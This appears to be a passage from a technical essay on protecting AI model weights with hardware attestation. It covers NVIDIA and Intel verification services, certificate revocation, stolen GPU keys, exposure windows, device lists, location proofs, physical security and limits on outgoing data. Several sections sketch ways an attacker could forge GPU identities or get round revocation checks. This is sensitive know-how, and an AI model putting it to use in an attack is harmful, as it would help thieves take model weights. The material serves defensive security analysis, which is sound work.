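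Intel Trust Authority, the verification service that checks a server's CPU and GPU together, forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, even when the CPU has passed. The verifier's nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the server then has to start attestation again.

Refusing is safer for the weights, but a failure at NVIDIA can then stop key releases everywhere. Servers that already hold a model can continue, while new and restarted servers have to wait. A lapsed account could have the same effect. NVIDIA announced that all three services would require an API key, a password for software, from 15 August 2025. In June 2026, Intel still described the NRAS key as optional but warned that requests without one might be throttled.

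Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which reduces the dependence on NRAS, but the company was still improving the verifier's error handling. An owner who uses it would need to test that it refuses a GPU when the status check fails.

For sites with no internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that stores reference files and OCSP data on site, by agreement with the company. NVIDIA's configuration template for hosting proprietary models also allows a local cache in place of a connection to NVIDIA.

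If revocation responses expire after 24 hours, someone must bring new ones into an air-gapped site every day, or the site must accept expired ones. A site that imported them weekly could trust a stolen key for up to seven extra days. Isolation partly offsets this risk, because only someone with access to the internal network, such as a dishonest employee, could use a stolen key with the site's key service.

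### Reporting a stolen key

NVIDIA's device-certificate site has a page for reporting compromises, and a separate NVIDIA channel takes reports of security flaws in any product. A researcher who had extracted a key could prove it without publishing the key, by signing a report that no genuine GPU would produce. SGAxe did this with an Intel key by signing a report that contained a nursery rhyme.

NVIDIA's public documentation lists no revoked GPU certificates. This is only weak evidence that NVIDIA has never revoked one, because the OCSP service reports the status of individual certificates and doesn't publish a list. Outsiders can check only the GPUs whose certificates they already have.

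Intel publishes a list of revoked processor certificates. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) reports that a copy downloaded in June 2025 contained entries marked "Key Compromise". The list was dated 12 June, and Intel's next update was due 30 days later. A verifier that waited for the scheduled update could therefore miss a newly revoked processor for a month, whereas it could miss a newly revoked GPU for a day.

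#### A verifier that never checked the list

The consultants examined Intel's list because dstack did not check it. Phala Network, dstack's developer, had rewritten Intel's verification library in another programming language without its check for revoked processor certificates. A thief with a revoked key could have kept using it against any service that relied on the new library.

zkSecurity rated the problem "low", a rating it mostly gives to flaws that are exploitable only in contrived situations. Few attackers have a stolen Intel key, so the rating is understandable. But once someone does have one, the missing check makes Intel's revocation useless. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the omission, because a verifier that never checks for revocation works perfectly with honest machines. Developers would have to test it with a certificate that they know the maker has revoked.

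Until Intel learns which key has leaked, the check Phala added can't stop an attack like TEE.fail, which fooled two applications built on dstack.

### Revoking one GPU, a firmware version or an intermediate certificate

NVIDIA can withdraw trust from a single GPU, from every GPU with a particular firmware version, or from every GPU certified under one intermediate certificate. These options cause very different amounts of disruption. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 H100s has ten provisioner certificates that each cover 10,000 GPUs, a firmware update takes each GPU out of service for half an hour, and getting new certificates for GPUs takes two weeks. These numbers are all invented.

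| | Revoke one GPU | Withdraw a firmware version | Revoke a provisioner certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak it answers | One chip's device identity key | A firmware flaw that exposes attestation keys | The provisioner's signing key |
| GPUs affected | 1 | Up to 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Computing time lost | That GPU's remaining life | 50,000 GPU-hours | 3,360,000 GPU-hours |
| What still works for a thief | Keys from other GPUs | A stolen device identity key | Keys copied from genuine GPUs, once NVIDIA recertifies them |

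#### One GPU

The Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises anyone whose GPU has a revoked certificate to stop using it and obtain a replacement. The GPU may still work perfectly, and its owner may be the victim of the key theft. If the GPU belongs to an eight-GPU server, a model that needs all eight can't run there until the replacement arrives, though this is a trivial loss for a large fleet.

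#### A firmware version

NVIDIA can withdraw a driver or firmware version by revoking the certificate behind that version's reference file. Verifiers then reject GPUs with that version, and operators have to install another. NVIDIA can also suspend the certificate temporarily by putting it on hold. Its software rejects certificates on hold by default, according to a copy of the software's instructions hosted by Socket, but a verifier can choose to accept them. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of each version's reference file, so operators can see a hold before their servers fail attestation.

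Old versions also expire without NVIDIA doing anything. In Intel's sample result, the certificates for the reference files expire in late 2027, while the GPU's own certificates last until 9999.

Withdrawing a firmware version protects against a stolen attestation key only if the thief can't use that key to claim a newer version. Gu and colleagues' account of the H100 left this unclear, but NVIDIA's error codes help settle it. NRAS compares a firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate with the one in its report, and NVIDIA lists a mismatch as an error. Intel's sample includes the same check for Blackwell. An attestation key stolen through a flaw in old firmware should therefore fail if the thief claims to run the corrected firmware. NVIDIA doesn't explain which parts of the firmware the identifier covers, so a key stolen through a flaw in a part it leaves out might still pass the check.

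The check doesn't stop a thief who has the device identity key, because the thief can use it to issue a matching certificate. If a firmware flaw exposed device identity keys, NVIDIA would have to release a fix and revoke every GPU whose key might have leaked. Without a record of which GPUs attackers had reached, it might have to revoke the whole fleet.

An operator might also try to reinstall the flawed firmware to steal a key. NVIDIA does not support downgrading its firmware for eight-GPU Hopper systems from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the hardware blocks the downgrade, it protects updated GPUs, but an attacker can keep a GPU that was never updated.

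#### An intermediate certificate

Revoking a provisioner's certificate blocks every fake GPU identity that a thief has created with the provisioner's key. In the example, it also disables 10,000 genuine GPUs and loses about 67 times as much computing time as updating the entire fleet's firmware. Other companies' GPUs would fail too if the same provisioner had certified them. NVIDIA would have good reason to investigate for days or weeks first, and the thief would continue to create identities during that time.

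The OCSP service might offer an easier defence. NVIDIA has no record of issuing a certificate to an invented GPU, so the service could return "unknown" for that GPU's certificate, and NRAS would refuse it. But NVIDIA doesn't document whether the service returns "unknown" for every certificate missing from its records or returns "good" unless NVIDIA has revoked the certificate.

A careful thief could probably get around the certificate status check. The sample request identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, not by its public key. The thief could buy one H100, read the serial number from its certificate, and issue a false certificate with the same number and a different key. The service would then report the status of the genuine GPU. To catch this, a verifier could fetch NVIDIA's own copy of that GPU's certificate and compare the public keys.

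### How long a stolen key would work in a 100,000-GPU fleet

Suppose a thief copies the device identity key of one H100 in the example fleet. The longest time that verifiers would continue to accept it is:

exposure window = time to detect the theft + time to publish the revocation + cached-status lifetime + interval between attestations

In the worst case, the last two terms add up. A verifier saves a "good" answer just before NVIDIA revokes the certificate and uses it until it expires. A fake GPU that passes attestation just before that expiry remains trusted until its next attestation. The final term applies only to machines already admitted, because a new request for a weight key requires a new attestation.

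For the illustration, assume that detection takes 90 days, publication takes three, saved answers last one day, and GPUs attest daily:

90 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 95 days

| Change | Exposure window |
|---|---|
| None | 95 days |
| Request a new status every time | 94 days |
| Request a new status every time and attest hourly | About 93 days |
| Detect the theft in 30 days | 35 days |
| Detect the theft in one day | 6 days |

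Hourly attestation would raise the fleet's load from 100,000 attestations a day to 2.4 million, or about 28 a second, but would cut less than a day from the window in which a stolen key works. Detection takes 90 days, 95% of the original window, so the key would still work for that long even if NVIDIA published a revocation instantly and every verifier learned of it immediately.

The 90 days is a guess that nobody has the data to improve. Most of the public evidence about stolen attestation keys comes from researchers who announced their own thefts. A criminal would keep quiet, so detection could take years or never happen. Intel's slow recovery from SGX flaws began after the flaws were known, so it corresponds only to the terms after detection.

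A thief could obtain a weight key on the first day of the window and keep that model permanently. During the remaining 94 days, they could collect later versions of the model or try to obtain models from other owners whose verifiers accept the same GPU.

### Why attestation failures don't reveal the theft

A copied key produces the same valid signatures as the original, and the genuine GPU continues to work normally, so no failure would prompt anyone to investigate. Physical inspection wouldn't help much. Staff examining 1,000 GPUs a month would need more than eight years to get through the fleet, and they might find no damage on the GPU whose key had leaked.

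The attestation failures that operators see often have innocent causes. For example, some older drivers don't recognise a memory repair on Hopper GPUs. In this repair, NVIDIA's diagnostic process permanently disables the faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, so that the customer doesn't have to return the GPU. NVIDIA lists five versions of its 550-series driver under which repaired GPUs might fail attestation, and recommends upgrading to version 550.127.05 or later.

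NVIDIA's general advice for a persistent measurement mismatch is to stop using the system and find one that passes. Someone who followed this advice might have replaced a GPU that needed only a new driver. For the repaired GPUs, NVIDIA instead suggested showing its advisory to security teams as confirmation that a known hardware change, not a breach, had caused the failures. This was reasonable, but it also gave a dishonest operator a plausible excuse for a failed attestation. A key service should keep refusing the GPU until it passes with the corrected driver.

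An emulator with a stolen key could have passed with any of the affected drivers, even as genuine repaired GPUs failed.

### Finding one identity in two places

A better sign of theft is the same GPU identity appearing in two places at nearly the same time. This means someone has copied the key or is relaying the genuine GPU's reports to another machine. Each attestation result contains a number unique to the GPU, so a verifier can check for such duplicates.

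NVIDIA has the most information for such a check. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS says that the company collects IP addresses along with each GPU's identity and certificates. It lists security as one purpose for collecting them but doesn't say whether NVIDIA looks for duplicates. In the example fleet, if the genuine GPU and the thief's copy both attested through NRAS every day, comparing their records could expose the theft within about a day of the copy's first use. That would shorten the exposure window from 95 days to six.

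Thieves could avoid this by buying an H100, extracting its key and never connecting the original again, so that only one machine uses that identity. They could also target model owners whose reports never reach NRAS. With local verification, NVIDIA receives only a request for the certificate's status, and no request at all while the verifier has a saved answer. An air-gapped site need not send NVIDIA anything. When Intel Trust Authority forwards a report to NRAS, the request comes from Intel, so its IP address may reveal nothing about where the GPU is.

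GPUs whose keys haven't been stolen also appear in new locations, because operators sell them, move them between buildings and route their traffic through other networks. If this made one GPU in a thousand look suspicious each month, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 false alarms a month, and staff would have to investigate them all to find one stolen key.

Overlapping sessions are stronger evidence of a stolen key than a new address is. An H100 assigned to a single confidential VM can't start a second session without a reset, so two VMs shouldn't be using it at once. A model owner's key service could record which GPUs it has admitted and refuse an identity that is still in use elsewhere. The service would need a reliable way to tell when a server had stopped, because otherwise it might keep refusing a crashed server's GPU. The owner wouldn't have to share these records, but couldn't use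 them to detect a thief using the identity against another company.

Catching that requires a shared record, which could reveal how many GPUs a company uses, where they are and when it adds more. NVIDIA could also link status requests to a customer's account through its API keys. An AI company or a government might not want NVIDIA, or anyone who broke into its systems, to have this information.

NVIDIA promises to delete the data when it no longer needs it. Deleting it quickly protects customers but makes it harder to notice an identity that reappears somewhere else months later. A shared service could store hashes of the identifiers and still detect repeats. Ordinary hashes wouldn't hide the identifiers from NVIDIA, which knows the identity of every GPU it has made and could hash them all to find the matches. The hash would have to include a secret that NVIDIA doesn't hold, so model owners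 would need to agree on someone else to keep it.

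## Limiting what one false machine can obtain

Every server that runs a model needs the same weights, so a false server that passes attestation once gets all of them. Encrypting each server's copy with a different key doesn't prevent this, because every copy decrypts to the same weights and a thief needs only one key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic, still advises against protecting too many copies with one key, in case that key leaks.

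Other secrets are easier to replace than model weights. Secret Network, for example, could at least protect later transactions by moving to a new consensus seed. Re-encrypting a model's weights doesn't affect the copy a thief already has, and revoking the false machine's certificate protects only the models it hasn't yet received. The research organisation RAND warned in 2024 that someone who stole a model's weights could abuse the model almost without restraint.

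The owner can't undo a theft, so it has to reduce in advance either how many machines could become the false one or how much that machine would receive.

### Accepting any GPU or only listed ones

A key service can accept every GPU with a valid NVIDIA certificate, or only the particular GPUs that the owner has listed. The open policy is convenient, because the owner can rent servers anywhere at short notice, but a leaked key from any GPU in the world is then enough to get the weights. If each key has the same small chance *p* of having leaked, and leaks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* eligible keys has leaked is

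1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 1 in 100,000. This figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one.

| Eligible GPUs | Chance that at least one key has leaked |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

Real leaks would be correlated. A single flaw could expose the keys of every H100, as Foreshadow did for two generations of Intel's Core processors. If the chance of such a flaw were 5%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 listed GPUs would be about 6%, and shortening the list could not bring it below 5%. A dishonest technician could also extract keys from a whole room of servers, so listed GPUs in the same building share a risk.

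The owner's list helps more against a deliberate attack than the table suggests, as long as the thief can't easily get to the listed machines. Under the open policy, a thief with a working attack can buy an H100 and extract its key in private, however rarely keys leak otherwise. That GPU would not be on the list, so the thief would have to reach one of the 1,000 GPUs that are.

### What belongs on the list

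*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted who could run its servers or began to do so, rather than admitting anyone with a valid attestation.

A list should identify each GPU by its public key rather than its serial number, because a thief with a stolen provisioner key could copy a serial number into a false certificate.

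The owner also needs to list the CPUs. If the list covered only GPUs, an attacker could still get in by combining a stolen Intel key with a report borrowed from a genuine GPU, as TEE.fail did, provided that GPU was on the list. If the list records which CPUs and GPUs share a server, the verifier can reject a mismatched pair without any new protocol. The attacker would then need a key from the same server as the GPU.

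NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* includes the server model, the type of CPU TEE, and the type and number of GPUs. Those details can't distinguish one H100 from another, so an owner who wants to enforce a list would have to collect each GPU's certificate as well.

Device lists also need maintenance because operators replace failed GPUs, and anyone who can add an entry can admit a false machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise note that anyone who can edit a key service's access policy can in effect decrypt the weights. They also warn that if the owner retires vulnerable software without removing it from the policy, an attacker could run it and use the permission it still has. Old hardware left on a device list would create a similar risk.

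### Inspecting servers before listing them

A device list can't show whether someone tampered with a GPU or extracted its key before the owner listed it. Apple tries to cover this earlier period for the servers that answer AI requests from iPhones and Macs. These servers contain Apple's own chips, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company enrols them:

1. During manufacture, Apple makes an inventory of each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them.
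2. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
3. When the server arrives at the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret in the server's own chip. Users' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

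An owner of NVIDIA servers could copy much of Apple's approach by comparing each board with reference images on delivery and recording its certificate before it enters service. But these checks would start later than Apple's, because NVIDIA and the server's manufacturer would already have handled the hardware. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that Apple's approach depends on one company controlling the hardware from manufacture onwards, and that outsiders can't verify it independently.

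Apple says that nobody can duplicate or extract the keys that decrypt users' requests, but it also plans for an attacker who has physical access to a server and defeats some of its hardware protection. Each user's device encrypts a request so that only a few servers can decrypt it, and the system that suggests those servers can't identify the user. An attacker who controls one server can therefore read only a small share of the requests and can't target a particular person's.

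This second defence doesn't work for weights. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers and five of them can read each request. A compromised server could then read about 0.5% of the requests, but it would hold the whole model. Apple designed the arrangement to protect users' data, which it can spread across many machines because each request is separate.

### Proving which data centre a machine is in

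A machine's attestation would also look the same after someone moved it out of the building where the owner inspected it. The essay on permissionless TEEs gives the example of Google Cloud, which publishes the firmware that starts its confidential VMs. Anyone can run that firmware on a TDX server at home and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose adding evidence from the cloud provider. They use the server's TPM, the standard security chip that also identifies NVIDIA's switch trays, and assume that the provider has certified it. On a server that a customer rents whole, the protocol works as follows:

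1. As the server starts, the processor measures the firmware and the host's operating system and records the results in the TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved state.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of the TPM's public key in the free field of its Intel quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives an Intel quote and a signed statement from the TPM. It checks that the hash matches and that the measurements in the two documents agree.

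If an attacker runs the VM at home and forwards the verifier's nonce to a TPM in the cloud, the VM's quote should identify a different TPM key from the one that signs the reply. The verifier can also time the replies, since forwarding over a long distance adds delay.

Intel has proposed a simpler method called Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the provider records the permanent identity of every processor in its fleet. For each server, it then signs a token containing a second identity, which appears in the server's attestations and changes after a factory reset. The verifier checks that the attestation and the token contain the same identity.

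The reset could also help after a key theft, because it would give the server a new identity. Forgeries made with the stolen key would still show the old identity, which verifiers could refuse once the provider withdrew its token. An H100 cannot be reset this way because its device identity key is fixed in its fuses.

#### What a location proof still takes on trust

These proofs show that a provider claims the machine as its own, but the provider's records may be wrong. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a data-centre operator who removes a server from the building without resetting it. Under POE, the server could keep presenting proof that it was in the data centre until its token expired or the provider updated its inventory.

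Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That is a sensible assumption for a large company's ordinary business, but a weaker one for a frontier model, which could be worth a great deal to a government or a competitor. It hardly applies to individual technicians, who don't bear the company's losses. A government could also order the provider to give it access, and the essay on permissionless TEEs notes that the provider might have to keep such an order secret from its customers.

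The TPM-based protocol also assumes that the processor's keys are safe. Someone with a stolen Intel key could forge a quote containing any TPM's hash, including the hash of the TPM in a cloud server they had rented. They would still need that TPM to sign the verifier's nonce, which a tenant might be able to arrange. A verifier could guard against this by also checking that the processor named in the quote belongs to the provider's fleet, as POE does.

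Neither design covers the GPU. A model owner would know that the CPU was in an approved data centre, but would still have to rely on the VM's software or a list of matched devices to connect a GPU to that CPU. When the essay appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for POE, AMD had announced no equivalent, and Google did not sign for the location of its TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Microsoft's Azure did provide a certificate from the operator.

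### Guards, seals and sensors

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five levels of protection, the highest being Security Level 5 (SL5). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of what this level would require, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They acknowledge contributions from security staff at several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft is meant to protect against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

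The price of an interposer doesn't matter to such an adversary, so the draft restricts physical access to the hardware. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices. These rules guard against the brief visit that an attack such as DDRop needs, but they would not stop two people working together.

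The draft also asks for accelerators that detect tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, including the computing cores and memory, and that may respond by erasing that data. Buyers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products fall short; Blackwell, for example, relies on the CPU's TEE for some of its protection. They urge AI companies to approach chip makers early because new hardware features take years to develop.

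A false alarm from a sensor could erase the keys of a healthy server, and an attacker can buy the same type of server and practise defeating its sensors in private. Erasing a key also doesn't help if the attacker has copied it.

The draft describes keys that the manufacturer burns into fuses as an accelerator's "unforgeable identity". That assumption deserves more doubt, because Buhren and Krachenfels extracted the fused secret behind AMD's endorsement keys with $42 of equipment. The draft's guards and network limits would still restrict a thief who had such a key, but an owner who adopted only the attestation requirements would have much less protection.

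### Approving each key release

A key service normally releases a weight key automatically when an attestation passes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of particularly risky models keep the service offline and connect it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. An attacker who sends a forged attestation at any other time gets no key. They also recommend logging every use of the key.

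Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. The system could enforce this cryptographically, for example by giving each person only part of the information needed to unlock the key. A single dishonest or deceived employee then could not release the key.

These people would see the same valid attestation that passed the automatic check, so they need other information to catch a forgery, and the maintenance schedule is probably the most useful. If a server requests the weight key when nobody has restarted it, an impostor may be using its identity. An attacker who could restart the real server, or who waited for planned maintenance, would look much less suspicious.

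Manual approval suits a small site with a few stable servers better than a large cloud service. The fleet of 100,000 GPUs in the earlier example would fill 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each. If every server restarted once a month, staff would have to consider about 417 requests a day, or 17 an hour, and would probably begin to approve them by habit. A server that crashed in the middle of the night might also have to wait for two people to approve its request.

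The owner must also decide where the key service runs. A cloud provider's own service is convenient, but the provider can reach it, and an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account could change its policy and decrypt the weights. An owner who runs the service on its own machine has to write the attestation checks correctly. The third choice in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's guide is to run the service inside the TEE that runs the model, so that the key never leaves it. At its two highest security levels, RAND's report effectively requires both this and a TEE that resists physical attack. Intel and AMD don't promise that their processors resist such attacks, so a server that uses them wouldn't meet the requirement by itself.

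### Slowing the data that leaves

Weights are very large, and a slow connection can make them impractical to copy. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. At 5 kilobits per second, sending it takes

(70 billion × 8 bits) ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 112 million seconds

or about three and a half years.

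The SL5 draft applies this idea to what it calls a Weight Enclave, an isolated network in a single building that contains every machine with direct access to the weights. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave, even if an attacker has taken over the servers inside undetected. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which Thiergart and colleagues admit could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

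The limit has to leave room for the model's answers. Suppose a site sends its users a million tokens (the pieces of words that a language model produces) every second, at four bytes each. A connection that fast could carry one terabyte of weights in about three days. An attacker who used the whole connection would interrupt the service and be noticed. Using 1% would be easier to hide, but would take 290 days. The draft therefore assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and suggests removing unneeded text, such as the model's intermediate reasoning, before it crosses the boundary.

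Keys are too small for any practical limit on outgoing data to stop them. At 5 kilobits per second, sending a 256-bit key that decrypts the weights takes about a twentieth of a second. Flashbots makes a similar point about stealing attestation keys, where a few secret bits can be enough to undermine the protection. A limit on outgoing data therefore protects the weights only if the encrypted files also stay inside. In the usual release procedure, the operator already has those files, so an attacker would need to get only the key out.

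The limit also fails if the false machine is outside the boundary and the key service accepts requests from other networks. A thief could then use a forged attestation to obtain the weight key directly. An owner can avoid this by putting the key service on the isolated network too, so that outsiders can't contact it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes sites built only to run finished models. These would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and would strictly separate the parts of the system. RAND says organisations could build such sites now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their fixed software, limited connections and restricted access would not suit most services.

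### Dividing the weights among servers

If no server holds the whole model, a single false server can't receive it. An owner could, for example, divide the model among ten groups of servers and encrypt each tenth with its own key. The key service would have to permanently assign each listed server to one group, so that a thief couldn't collect all the parts by restarting one false server.

Under the earlier assumption of independent leaks, this looks extraordinarily safe. With 1,000 servers in ten groups of 100, and one chance in 100,000 that any server's key has leaked, the chance of a leak in every group is about

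(1/1,000)¹⁰ = 1 in 10³⁰

When a model is divided among ten servers, someone who has broken into one can use the same method on the other nine. If each server needed its own DDRop interposer, the parts for all ten would cost $1,590. Dividing the model still forces the attacker to reach more machines without being caught, which is a real obstacle for an outsider or a technician with access to one room, but a small one for a company that owns all the servers.

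Permanent groups also make the service less flexible, because a failed server needs a replacement from the same group. The servers have to pass intermediate results to each other over a network, so a model that would fit on one server runs more slowly when it is split. Each part still consists of ordinary, readable weights, so a thief with nine tenths of a model might be able to train a substitute for the rest.

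Secure multi-party computation would avoid this last weakness. It splits data into shares that reveal nothing individually, and several machines compute on them together. The essay on permissionless TEEs recommends considering it when one compromised operator would otherwise expose a secret, but warns that it adds delay, lowers throughput and greatly increases network traffic. These drawbacks are particularly hard to accept for large AI models, which already need expensive hardware to answer quickly.

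### When the host owns the building

An AI company that runs its weights in its own data centre can use most of these defences together. It knows which servers it bought, can inspect them, and can keep the key service off the internet, so a key stolen from someone else's GPU is of no use there. The company still has to worry about its own staff and network intruders, and attestation gives it a further check on both.

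The same defences are much weaker when the owner distrusts the host. The 1% figure for a list of 1,000 no longer means much, because the host has physical access to every listed server and decides whether to attack. The host would also sign its own location proofs, employ the guards who respond to tamper alarms, and run the network that is supposed to limit outgoing data.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places outside the owner's control where a model might run: a cloud, a provider near the network's edge, and a customer's own premises. Their design requires the service provider to guarantee that the private key behind its attestations hasn't leaked, and they list forged attestations among the remaining risks. A contract may give that guarantee some force when the provider is a large cloud company. On a customer's premises, the customer is also the service provider, so the guarantee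 would come from the party the owner wants to keep away from the weights.

New accelerators could remove part of the host's advantage by decrypting the weights themselves, so that the CPU never has the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such a design, and Thiergart and colleagues cite a research version from 2024, Ascend-CC. Ascend-CC also checks the order of the accelerator's tasks, because a hostile host might combine several permitted operations to extract data. A stolen accelerator attestation key would still defeat the design, since the owner would encrypt the weights for a false accelerator.

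Until such hardware is available, the owner's most reliable control is choosing which models to send to hosts. The SL5 draft keeps the most capable models inside Weight Enclaves and allows lower-risk models to run elsewhere. Similarly, an owner could keep its newest model on its own machines and send hosts a smaller or older one whose theft it could tolerate. It must choose before the first key release, because a host may need only one release to steal the model.
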